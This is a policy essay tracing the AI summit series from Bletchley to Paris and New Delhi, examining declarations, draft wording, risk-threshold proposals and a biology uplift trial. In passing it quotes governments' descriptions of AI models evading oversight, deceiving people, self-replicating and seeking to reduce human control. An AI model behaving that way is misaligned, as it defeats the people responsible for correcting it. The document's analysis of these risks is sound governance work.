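# The retreat of governments from international AI safety cooperation, from Bletchley to Paris

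## The AI summits, and two explanations of the change

The AI summits are a series of international meetings at which governments, companies and researchers discuss artificial intelligence (AI), especially the dangers of its most advanced forms. At the first, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed a joint declaration on the risks of advanced AI (UK government, 2023). The declaration warned of catastrophic harm. Fifteen months later, the closing statement of the Paris summit omitted that warning, and neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed the statement. The change looks like a retreat from international cooperation on AI safety, but whether it was one depends on what governments had originally agreed to.

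In 2018 a House of Lords committee suggested holding a global summit in London on the ethical use of AI by the end of 2019. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recounts that the date passed without a summit, and that the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 then increased British worries about more severe risks. The series of summits that followed has no charter or fixed membership. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo that thirty specialists wrote just before the Paris summit, describes the series as improvised and heavily reliant on each host's ability to organise a complex event quickly and extract commitments from the guests.

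### Frontier AI and its risks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task. Governments endorsed a common definition of frontier AI in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. It covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", along with some specialised systems that could cause harm. This definition is relative to the best models of the day. A model at the frontier in 2023 is well behind it now, so any agreement about frontier AI needs a way to keep its scope current.

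AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against human intent and people cannot reliably stop or correct it. In summit politics, "AI safety" also refers to the agenda that governments set at Bletchley, so the phrase can be contentious even among people who want AI to be safe.

In the Bletchley Declaration, governments gave their reasons for cooperating. They feared deliberate misuse of AI and failures to control it, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they admitted that the dangers were hard to predict because nobody fully understood what the models could do. They called many of the risks "inherently international in nature" without spelling out why, but the reasons are easy to see. A model trained in one country can serve users in every other, and a leaked copy cannot be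 recalled. A pathogen or computer worm made with its help can also spread across borders. In addition, a government that restrains only its own developers puts them at a disadvantage to foreign rivals, so each government has a reason to wait for the others. This incentive explains why separate national rules might not be enough and why common rules are hard to agree on.

A risk threshold is a stated level of capability or danger, such as the ability to give real help to someone building a biological weapon, at which a model counts as a severe risk unless safeguards are in place. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. The United Kingdom launched the first around the time of Bletchley, and several have since changed their names. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, but the Trump administration,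 which shortens it to SI, often uses the word for AI in general.

### Declarations and binding agreements

A summit declaration, or statement, is a text that governments endorse politically. Parliaments do not ratify it, and it creates no legal duties, so a government that ignores it breaks a promise without breaking the law. A binding agreement is a treaty or convention that creates legal duties for the states that ratify it.

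The European Union's handling of the Paris statement illustrates how light the first kind of commitment is. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) is a notice about the approval of a non-binding instrument. The Council opened the procedure on 5 February 2025, and every delegation had voted in favour by the evening of 6 February, whereas treaties commonly take years to ratify. The declaration of the 2026 summit in New Delhi is also non-binding. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI Summit in India concludes with 86 countries signing New Delhi Declaration* (2026), it obliges no signatory to pass a law or make a regulation.

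These texts do mention binding law in passing. At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers affirmed the importance of acting consistently with the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention. But those treaties already bound their members, and the ministers added no new binding duties.

Even a voluntary declaration can have effects. Velasco and colleagues argue that holding the summits regularly turned early discussion into firmer promises. They point out that at the Seoul summit, governments got AI companies to agree, also voluntarily, to present risk management frameworks in Paris.

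### Chronology

| Date | Host | Official name | Main text | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Declaration | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Republic of Korea, with the United Kingdom as co-chair | AI Seoul Summit | Seoul Declaration (leaders); Seoul Ministerial Statement (ministers) | Yes, both | Yes, both | No, neither |
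| 10–11 February 2025 | France | AI Action Summit | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | No | No | Yes |
| February 2026 | India | AI Impact Summit | New Delhi Declaration | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 21–22 June 2027 (planned) | Switzerland | Geneva AI Summit | None yet | – | – | – |

The Seoul entries use the list of signatories in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Ten countries and the European Union signed the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the European Union signed the ministerial statement. China took part in the discussions but did not sign the ministerial statement, as the consultancy Access Partnership noted. For Paris, the copy of the declaration on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the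 European Union and the African Union Commission. Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reported that neither country immediately explained why. The Geneva dates come from the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The United Arab Emirates is to host the 2028 summit, according to The National's *New global AI declaration* (2026).

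Countries can still sign these declarations after the summits end. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024, almost a year after the summit. The New Delhi declaration had the support of 86 countries and two organisations when India announced it, and the list kept by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) now has 90 countries, the European Union and a United Nations agricultural fund.

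The last three columns don't measure support for AI safety. All three governments endorsed both the Bletchley text, which was a warning, and the New Delhi text, which is mostly about access to AI and describes its initiatives as voluntary. A row of three yeses can mean that the governments agreed to do something together, or that the text required so little that none had reason to refuse. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to endorse the Paris document, but that amounts to abandoning an earlier plan only if such a plan existed and the refusal ended their part in it.

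Only the first summit had "safety" in its official name, which may suggest that governments were retreating from it. Here too there is an innocent explanation. A host that prefers another subject may change the programme without any government changing its mind about catastrophic risk. Before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues observed that the French hosts had widened the programme to subjects such as the future of work and culture, and worried that the focus of the series might drift. They recommended keeping advanced AI as the core, with a separate track for everything else.

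### Two explanations

The first explanation is that workable proposals existed but governments lost the political will to support them. Political will here means a government's readiness to accept sacrifices or limits to reach a goal, as shown by what it signs, funds and carries out. If this explanation is right, the proposals are still available, and the task is to persuade governments to take them up again.

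The second explanation is that governments agreed only that they were concerned. They put that concern in writing but never had a plan that all of them could accept. If that is right, there is no earlier plan to return to. Someone would first have to work out an agreement that rival powers could accept, and more political will would not by itself produce one.

The early record can be read to support either explanation. Velasco and colleagues judged the first two summits successful and listed their results: the first international declaration on the safety of advanced AI, voluntary safety commitments from leading companies in several regions, an international scientific report, and national AI safety institutes in the United Kingdom, the United States and elsewhere. A supporter of the first explanation sees a programme under way, with institutions and money behind it. A sceptic can reply that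 nothing on the list obliges one government to do anything for another. In a statement published by the UK Parliament, the British government described what was agreed at Bletchley as "initial". Supporters of the first explanation can take this to mean a beginning that others later cut short, while sceptics can take it as an admission that the substance was still to come.

### Five tests of a working proposal

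The dispute depends on what counts as a workable proposal. Here the term means a written plan that names actions, actors and dates, and that the key governments could have adopted. Five tests make this definition more exact.

1. A written text names specific actions. "Test every model above a stated level of capability before release" is a specific action. "Deepen understanding of the risks" is an aspiration, and no government could ever be shown to have failed at it.
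2. The governments whose firms build frontier models accepted it, above all the United States and China. Other states can draft and convene, but they cannot restrain companies outside their reach. Ritchie and colleagues make this point about the United Kingdom, which brought both powers to Bletchley while having neither Washington's influence over the AI industry nor Beijing's economic weight.
3. Each action has someone responsible for it and a date.
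4. Others can check compliance. The means by which one state checks that another is keeping an agreement are called verification, and without them a government that keeps its word has no way of knowing whether it is the only one doing so.
5. A breach has a consequence. This need not be a court judgment. Loss of access to a market or to shared information would do.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, shows that an international agreement can meet this standard. It listed the substances and set dates for cutting them. The United States and other large producers joined. Members had to report their figures, and the parties created a procedure for handling those that fell short. Velasco and colleagues credit part of the protocol's success to a clearly defined scope, which is harder to achieve for AI, whose most advanced systems change every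 few months.

It is partly fair to object that the tests are so strict that almost any plan would fail, which would decide the argument for the second explanation in advance. The Biological Weapons Convention is binding law but has no inspectorate, so it would do badly on the fourth test, yet few people would say that its members agreed on nothing. It is therefore better to look at which tests a plan passes than to require it to pass them all. If a plan met the first three and then lost its backers, that would be real evidence of lost support, even if it had not yet settled how to check compliance or punish a breach. A political agreement short of a treaty could also pass most of the tests if it had named tasks, dates and published results.

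### Which results would favour which explanation

Timing matters most for the first explanation. The clearest support for it would be a plan that once passed the first three tests with the backing of both the United States and China, and that one of them later abandoned although its text had not changed. A withdrawn endorsement, a budget cut or a deadline that a government missed without explanation could show that it had abandoned the plan. The more of the five tests the plan had passed beforehand, the stronger the case that governments gave up something workable.

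If the second explanation is right, the texts that both the United States and China accepted will be vague. They will fail the first and third tests, and the last two tests will have nothing to apply to. Texts with specific duties, checks and penalties will be drafts by academics, campaigners or smaller states, and will fail the second test because the United States, China or both never accepted them. If no text ever passed both the first and second tests, it is hard to see what governments could have retreated from.

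The results may well not fit a single explanation. Suppose the United States and its allies accepted a plan with set dates for testing models together, China never joined, and the United States later lost interest. Support would then have fallen among the allies, but the United States and China would never have agreed on a plan in the first place. The explanation could also differ by subject, since sharing test methods requires far less of a government than limiting what its companies may build.

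The two explanations are hardest to tell apart when governments promised to write a proposal but dropped the work before there was a text to judge. Such a case seems to support the second explanation, because no plan existed. But there may have been no plan because governments had lost the will to write one, and then both explanations describe the same event. The effort that went into the drafting can distinguish them. If officials had staff, money and a deadline and then lost them, governments withdrew their support. If nobody ever started, the promise was probably never more than an expression of concern.

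## Bletchley, November 2023: a shared warning without obligations

The Bletchley Declaration is the starting point for any claim that governments retreated, because it was the first statement on the dangers of AI that all the leading AI powers endorsed. The idea of the summit came partly from the industry. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in May 2023 and argued that the United Kingdom could lead an international meeting. That month all three signed a one-sentence public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sunak announced the summit in June, saying he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation".

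### What the declaration contains

The Bletchley Declaration begins with the benefits of AI, then covers everyday harms such as bias and threats to privacy, and reaches frontier AI only in the fourth paragraph. There, governments described failures of control as "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a system might do something other than what people wanted. They also raised concerns about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the spread of disinformation, and warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They did not say how likely such harm was or name any capability that would make a model too dangerous to release.

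What they undertook to do about the danger comes down to four things.

| Undertaking | Qualifying words | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Identify risks of shared concern and build a common scientific understanding of them | "in the context of a wider global approach" | None |
| Build "respective risk-based policies" in each country | "as appropriate"; approaches "may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks" | None |
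| Support an international network of research on frontier AI safety | "including through existing international fora" | None |
| Meet again | None | 2024 |

The most important word here is "respective", because each government promised only to have policies of its own, not to adopt a common one. A state could keep that promise by licensing every advanced model or by only publishing advice. Governments were just as cautious about joint action, resolving to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". They also agreed that countries should consider a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation, which any government reluctant to regulate could cite in its defence.

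The signatories said the developers of the most powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. They encouraged these companies to be open about how they would measure and reduce dangerous capabilities, but set no requirements for them either.

The declaration therefore passes the second of the five tests, since the United States and China both accepted it, but does badly on the rest. It sets no limit on what anyone may build and no deadline except the year of the next meeting, and it gives governments no way to check on one another. A government that ignored it entirely would face embarrassment at most.

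### From the October draft to the final text

Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*, quoted parts of an earlier draft of the declaration, dated 16 October, which Britain had sent to the governments attending. Officials hoped to settle the wording by 25 October, a week before the summit opened.

The final text kept the draft's word "catastrophic" but softened other wording. Harm from the "most dangerous capabilities" of AI models became harm from their "most significant capabilities", and "potentially dangerous" systems became "potentially harmful" ones. The draft's opening principle was that AI "must" be safe, which the final text changed to "should". The largest change concerns loss of control. In the draft, AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". The final text mentions only "unintended issues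 of control", a phrase broad enough to cover an ordinary malfunction.

Milligan and Deutsch wrote before the final text appeared, so their report cannot show who asked for these changes. China, the United States or another participant may have done so, or British officials may have had second thoughts. Whoever asked for them, the changes toned down the draft's vivid account of loss of control. The quoted passages of the draft contain no duty or limit that the final text dropped, and the draft already asked companies only for "context-appropriate" transparency.

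### How China and the United States came to sign

Sunak had to defend inviting China against hawks in his own Conservative Party. Ritchie and colleagues report that his team did not know whether China would accept, but judged that an agreement without Beijing would mean far less. A week before the summit, Sunak (2023) argued in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* that there could be no serious strategy for AI without at least trying to involve every leading AI power.

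Two weeks before the summit, on 17 October, the United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China, and the Chinese foreign ministry accused it of violating the principles of competition and a market economy. *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) described Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, sharing a stage at the summit with Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology. Wu told the delegates that Beijing was willing to "enhance dialogue and communication" on AI safety, according to The San Juan Daily Star, and called the technology "uncertain, unexplainable" and lacking in transparency.

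He also defended the open release of AI models, from which China benefits, and said every nation has the right to develop and use AI. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a military affairs think tank, took the second remark as a reference to the chip restrictions. The declaration mentions neither open release nor chip restrictions. China and the United States could both endorse it because it avoided their disputes and required neither to change a policy. The Washington Post's *Global adversaries and allies reach first agreement on containing AI risks* (2023) described the declaration as a set of guiding principles that the two had worked out with the European Union, Britain and 24 other nations.

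Experts disagreed about how much this meant. Drexel told Henshall that anyone who saw the two countries coming together on AI was missing "the forest for the trees", since Washington had declared "something close to economic war" on China over the technology. He thought Beijing might be taking part in safety talks partly to buy time for its own developers. Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, answered that rivals can cooperate on a narrow common interest without friendly relations, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The treaty does show that rivals can cooperate, but it gave its members specific duties and came with international inspections, neither of which the United States and China agreed to in 2023.

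Some evidence suggests that Chinese concern was genuine. A few days before the summit, several Chinese academics, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, co-wrote a paper calling for tighter regulation of advanced AI. Drexel suspected that they had cleared it with officials first. Even so, cooperation with China went no further than the declaration. On the second day the British held talks with a smaller group of countries, and the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a separate statement on testing new models, does not include China in its list of governments.

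### What Britain wanted, and what others brought

In his speech before the summit, Sunak said he would ask other governments for a joint statement on the nature of the risks, which he got, and a "truly global expert panel". The attending countries and organisations would nominate the panel, which would publish a report on the state of AI science. He took the idea from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments. Milligan and Deutsch saw a document in which Britain proposed such a report every year, and a person familiar with the discussions told them that Britain also wanted a follow-up meeting every six months. It got most of the meetings it wanted, as South Korea agreed to co-host a small virtual summit within six months and France agreed to hold the next full one a year later.

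Kinnard (2023), in *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*, reported for the Associated Press that binding rules were not among the summit's goals. Sunak asked how governments could "write laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand", and preferred to build up expertise inside the state first. His "ultimate goal", for some later date, was for countries to work together to ensure that AI systems are safe before release, but he proposed no procedure for this.

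This weakens the idea that Britain arrived with a strong plan and other governments blocked it. The resistance reporters described was about leadership. Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) describes Britain as a junior partner upstaged by the United States. Sunak had announced the world's first AI safety institute the week before. On the opening day, Raimondo told the summit that the United States would create its own, adding that "we will compete as nations". Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech on American efforts at the US embassy, away from the conference, two days after President Biden had signed an executive order on AI. Anand Menon, director of the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, called the timing "insensitive".

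Officials on both sides denied any rift. A British official told Bloomberg that Washington had disclosed its plans for an institute months earlier, and Sunak said that he welcomed a second institute to work with. Two institutes can test more models than one, but the announcement also showed that the United States would keep its own testing capacity rather than back a British body. Milligan and Deutsch found that the European Commission was pressing for an international process on frontier safety and for an approach that would fit the EU's own AI legislation.

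Stronger ideas did come up in the rooms at Bletchley. In the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the British hosts recorded several that participants had raised:

- Governments could put the companies' voluntary commitments on a legal footing.
- Developers could have to prove a model safe before release, with a presumption that it is dangerous until they do. Thresholds of capability would serve as "gates".
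- Governments could test models early in training, and not only shortly before or after release.
- Standards could fix how often a system may fail or surprise its users.

These are much closer to working proposals than anything in the declaration. A rule that developers must prove safety, for example, specifies what must be done and by whom. But the summary does not identify the participants who proposed these rules, so it is unclear whether any of them represented a government, let alone Washington or Beijing. The participants agreed to return to the list at the Korean and French summits, but it is hard to judge how far governments had committed themselves even to discussing it seriously.

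### The scientific report

The expert report was the summit's most durable joint product. On the second day the countries represented there, including the United States and China, agreed to support it. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) sets out its mandate. The United Kingdom commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who had won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, to chair the report. A group of academics would support him, representatives of the participating countries would advise, and Britain would provide the secretariat. The report would summarise existing research on frontier AI rather than produce new research, and would come out before the next summit.

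Sunak had proposed that the nominated panel itself publish the report, but under the final mandate the governments' nominees advise and the academics write it.

The mandate also rules out "policy or regulatory recommendations". The British statement confirms this but gives no reason. One likely reason is that Sunak chose the IPCC as his model, and it also reports on evidence and leaves the choice of policy to governments. Another is that the declaration's signatories had just agreed that national approaches could differ, and a report recommending one approach would have reopened the question. Countries as different as the United States and China could send advisers to a review of the evidence more easily than to a body that might tell them what to do.

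The interim edition came out in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit, according to *Publication of the International Scientific Report*, a notice on the Effective Altruism Forum. By then it was called the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI. DevelopmentAid's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight* describes an advisory panel from 30 nations, with representatives of the United Nations and the European Union. Two full editions followed under the shorter name International AI Safety Report, in January 2025 before the Paris summit and in February 2026 before the New Delhi summit.

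This proposal worked on a small scale. It named a task, a person responsible and a date, the United States and China both backed it at the start, and Bengio's team completed the work. Governments at Bletchley were evidently able to agree on a specific joint project when it required little of them and could not lead to advice they would have to refuse.

### Criticism, and the organisers' reply

Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) cited complaints that the summit added one more process to a crowded field, which already included the Global Partnership on AI. *The AI Safety Summit*, a commentary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, noted complaints that civil society and campaign groups had too small a role, and that the French president and German chancellor had stayed away.

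Others thought that Sunak was looking too far ahead. The University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023) quotes Lionel Tarassenko, a professor of electrical engineering, warning that extrapolation is "a very inexact process". In her embassy speech, Kinnard reported, Harris called for action on the "full spectrum" of risks, not only existential ones such as AI-designed bioweapons. The hosts responded in the chair's summary that work on frontier risks and work on present harms were not mutually exclusive, but they admitted that participants disagreed about which should come first. Sunak had conceded in his speech that some experts thought the worst outcomes would never happen, but he argued that the consequences would be so serious that leaders had to act even if the probability was small.

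The complaint that the outcome was weak is harder to answer. The Lowy Institute's *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit* dismissed the declaration as "a jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes", and ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* argued that the declaration's omissions would matter more than its contents. Peter Kyle, then the opposition's technology spokesman, called for binding requirements on the companies building powerful AI. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute disputed Sunak's main reason for waiting to regulate, which was that AI was not yet well enough understood. In Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), he argued that years of research had already explained much about how AI works and mapped its social and ethical risks.

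In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) called the meeting "only the beginning of the conversation", but claimed that its achievements showed "both the political will and the capability to control this technology". The declaration is weak evidence of political will, because it did not require any government to give anything up.

A better defence of the summit is that it spurred other governments and companies to act faster, as the Carnegie Endowment (2023) argued. Its examples included a draft code of conduct from the G7 group of large democracies and the appointment of the first director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Much of this was already under way, so the summit probably served more as a deadline for the work than as its cause. Even the British government moved a little towards its critics afterwards. In February 2024, as Ritchie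 and colleagues note, it predicted that every jurisdiction would "in time" want mandatory rules for the most capable general-purpose models, but it put off writing its own.

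## Seoul, May 2024: the promise to agree risk thresholds

At Bletchley, participants had put off the question of capability thresholds to the next two summits. Governments took it up six months later at the AI Seoul Summit, which South Korea and the United Kingdom co-chaired on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day, leaders of ten countries and the European Union met by video and signed the Seoul Declaration. In the text published by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, they affirm their "common dedication to fostering international cooperation and dialogue" on AI, which commits them to very little. They also agreed that their public research institutes would cooperate on safety science. The next day, a larger group of ministers made a more specific promise.

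### Two severe risks and a deadline

Ministers from 27 countries, including the United States, and a representative of the European Union signed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They recognised that a frontier model could pose a severe risk if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. They also recognised that a model could pose a severe risk if it could evade human oversight by getting round its safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without explicit human approval.

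The passage on oversight is much plainer than the Bletchley Declaration's phrase "unintended issues of control". Ministers referred to a model's "propensity" to evade oversight, meaning what it tends to do as well as what it can do. They left out cyberattacks, which governments had listed among their main worries at Bletchley. The weapons clause covers only non-state actors, not how a state might use AI in its own weapons programme.

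The promise about thresholds comes near the end, in paragraph W3. The signatories planned to work with companies, civil society and academia to identify the thresholds at which risks become severe without safeguards, and to define the capabilities that could create such risks. They planned this "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit, which was about nine months away.

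The ministers had stated an ambition, which is weaker than an undertaking, and a government can consider a proposal without adopting it. They also did not write that the thresholds would be common to all of them. The British government presented the promise more boldly in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, announcing that countries were "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, said that countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe" and that Britain would keep the leading role. Computer Weekly's headline, *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk*, followed the bolder reading, though its reporter remarked that the statement "lacked specificity".

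China's absence from the list of signatories mattered more than the wording. The British government said that Chinese officials, academics and companies had attended and discussed future collaboration, but it did not explain why Beijing had not signed. Any threshold set under paragraph W3 would therefore have begun as an agreement between the United States and its partners, and China would still have needed persuading to accept it.

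Even so, the ministers' promise comes closer to a working proposal than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. It set a task and a deadline, so anyone could check in February 2025 whether the proposals existed. But the ministers named no ministry, institute or official to write them.

### What a usable threshold needs

A risk threshold can measure several different things. In aviation, regulators limit the probability of disaster. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a blog post from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, cites the US Federal Aviation Administration, which allows no more than a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely.

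Legislators have so far preferred to regulate models by the amount of computation used to train them, because it is easy to measure. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and President Biden's 2023 executive order set its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>, as the OECD noted in its *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*. This measure is weak because a model's danger depends on much more than the size of its training run.

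The Seoul ministers described capabilities instead, which avoids having to estimate the odds of a catastrophe that has never happened. But a capability threshold needs five parts before anyone can apply it: the capability, a test for it, a pass mark (the result that puts a model over the threshold), a body that runs the test, and a required response. The table below completes the biological weapons clause with an invented example in the last column, which no government has proposed.

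| Part | What ministers agreed at Seoul | A possible completion |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Meaningful help to non-state actors with biological weapons | Help that enables people without laboratory training to produce a virus |
| Test | None, though ministers mentioned "defining and measuring" capabilities | A trial with a harmless virus, in which one group uses the model and another does not |
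| Pass mark | None | The group with the model succeeds at least twice as often |
| Body that runs the test | None, though ministers favoured "credible external evaluations" | A government AI safety institute, before release |
| Required response | "Appropriate mitigations" | The developer withholds the model until new safeguards pass a second test |

Governments could disagree over each gap in the middle column. The United States might want its own institute to test American models, while another country might refuse to accept the result. A company might argue that a model's refusal to answer dangerous questions is a sufficient safeguard, while a government might want the model kept off the market. These are matters for negotiation, but the pass mark is harder to agree on because it also depends on evidence that nobody had in 2024.

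### How hard the pass mark is to set

The best evidence came two years after Seoul, from a trial much like the one in the example. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 77 to work with the internet and large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, and the other 76 to work with the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

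For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a laboratory in Massachusetts on tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus. The researchers told them the goal of each task but gave them no instructions, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Only four of the 77 people with AI help (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6%), which suggests that the models gave no meaningful help. But 68.8% of the AI group succeeded at growing human cells, against 55.3% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues broke the work into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A regulator would have cleared the models if the threshold was finishing the whole sequence, but would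 have had reason to worry if it was progress through the steps.

Choosing a number would not have been enough either. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an uncertainty range from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI help made success less likely, to 2.62 times. If the threshold were a doubling of the success rate, as in the invented example, nobody could tell from this trial whether the models had crossed it.

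The trial was large for its field but still too small. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Outside experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success. A clear answer would have required far more participants, or more time for each. Companies also release new models every few months, and two came out during the trial, so the help available changed while the researchers were measuring it.

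Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Newer models, better tools or more skilled users could get more out of AI, and the participants' difficulty in getting accurate answers may explain part of the result. The researchers also note that there is no consensus on what counts as meaningful help for a novice. The Seoul clause has the same gap, since the ministers used the phrase "meaningfully assist".

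Governments could still set a threshold using written tests of a model's biological knowledge, which are quick and cheap, if they accept that the tests exaggerate the danger. Hong and colleagues point out that leading models already outperform experts on such tests, yet the models gave novices little help in the laboratory. A threshold based on written tests would catch models early, perhaps including many harmless ones. One based on laboratory trials would be more accurate but might identify dangerous models too late. The choice depends on how much delay to useful products a government will accept for caution's sake, and ministers could have made it in 2024 without waiting for better data. Regulators elsewhere often act on expert judgement when evidence is limited.

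### The proposals written for Paris

A think tank, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), made this case before the Paris summit. In CFG's *Policy Recommendations for the AI Action Summit*, Eva Behrens and Bengüsu Özcan argued that imperfect thresholds would protect the public better than waiting for certainty, and cited radiology and food safety as fields where expert consensus had filled in for missing data. They addressed the signatories of the Seoul statement directly and asked them to do four things:

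- agree that the world needs standard international risk thresholds, and commit after the summit to helping develop them;
- adopt interim thresholds at once and revise them regularly;
- agree on definitions of terms such as "frontier AI", "evaluation" and "deception", with a working group to write them;
- create national regulators by the end of 2025 to apply the international standards and check compliance.

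The proposed interim thresholds combined a limit on training computation with three capabilities a model might have: helping with biological synthesis, replicating itself, and altering and improving its own code. The summits would keep them up to date until a permanent body could take over, perhaps one that grew out of the AI safety institutes.

This was the most complete plan published for the summit, and it answers some of the objections to W3. It lists capabilities, gives a date and specifies a type of body responsible for enforcement. But Behrens and Özcan did not specify a test for any of the three capabilities or a figure for the limit on computation, though they offered the European and American numbers as precedents. They also did not say what a company must do when its model crosses a threshold. A summit that adopted the paper in full would have agreed to start setting thresholds,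 with most of the technical work still to do. The paper came from a think tank, and no government backed it.

Academic work was at an earlier stage. A month after Seoul, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) were still asking what level of risk is acceptable in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. A university proposal, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), came out in March, a month after the Paris summit. According to its introduction, the Biden administration told federal agencies in October 2024 to identify and prohibit "unacceptable levels of risk" from AI applications. This domestic instruction was separate from the ministers' promise to develop proposals for Paris.

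The OECD made the largest effort to find common ground. It opened a public consultation in July 2024, which drew 45 participants. In September and October, it worked with researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the University of Oxford to survey experts. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) report in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* that 166 of the 379 experts they invited took part, rating 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

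The experts agreed on what makes a good threshold. They wanted outsiders to be able to verify it (an average of 1.56) and authorities to be able to enforce it (1.46), and they firmly rejected leaving companies to set thresholds alone (−1.43). They were much less sure about the details. Nearly a third neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical. They reached no consensus on how to justify a particular threshold, or on what a company should do about a breach beyond disclosing it.

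Experts inside and outside industry also differed on points that any government proposal would have had to settle. Those outside industry tended to agree that training computation should determine which systems get closer scrutiny (0.79), while those in industry leaned slightly against it (−0.17). Both groups agreed that a company should notify an independent public body when its model crosses a capability threshold, but industry's support was much weaker (0.5 against 1.33). Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that asking so many questions about thresholds may have implied that thresholds were desirable.

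The survey could have contributed to a proposal for Paris, but its organisers asked experts about the general design of thresholds, not about any specific threshold. They published the full results only in August 2025, six months after the summit.

### Why no government proposal appeared

No government is known to have proposed thresholds between the Seoul and Paris summits, and the public accounts of the work on thresholds at Paris do not mention a proposal. Officials may have circulated a draft in private, but the Paris statement contains no thresholds.

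On 14 November 2024 the survey team presented early results to an OECD expert group on the future of AI. According to the OECD's summary (2025), some participants doubted that thresholds were always the right tool. They suggested that thresholds suit cases where danger rises sharply past a certain point, as with speed limits, but might not suit others. One proposal for the group's 2025 projects was to identify technically achievable and politically feasible "red lines", or limits that no AI system should cross. One expert called this proposal timely, but the group settled on writing scenarios of how AI might develop instead.

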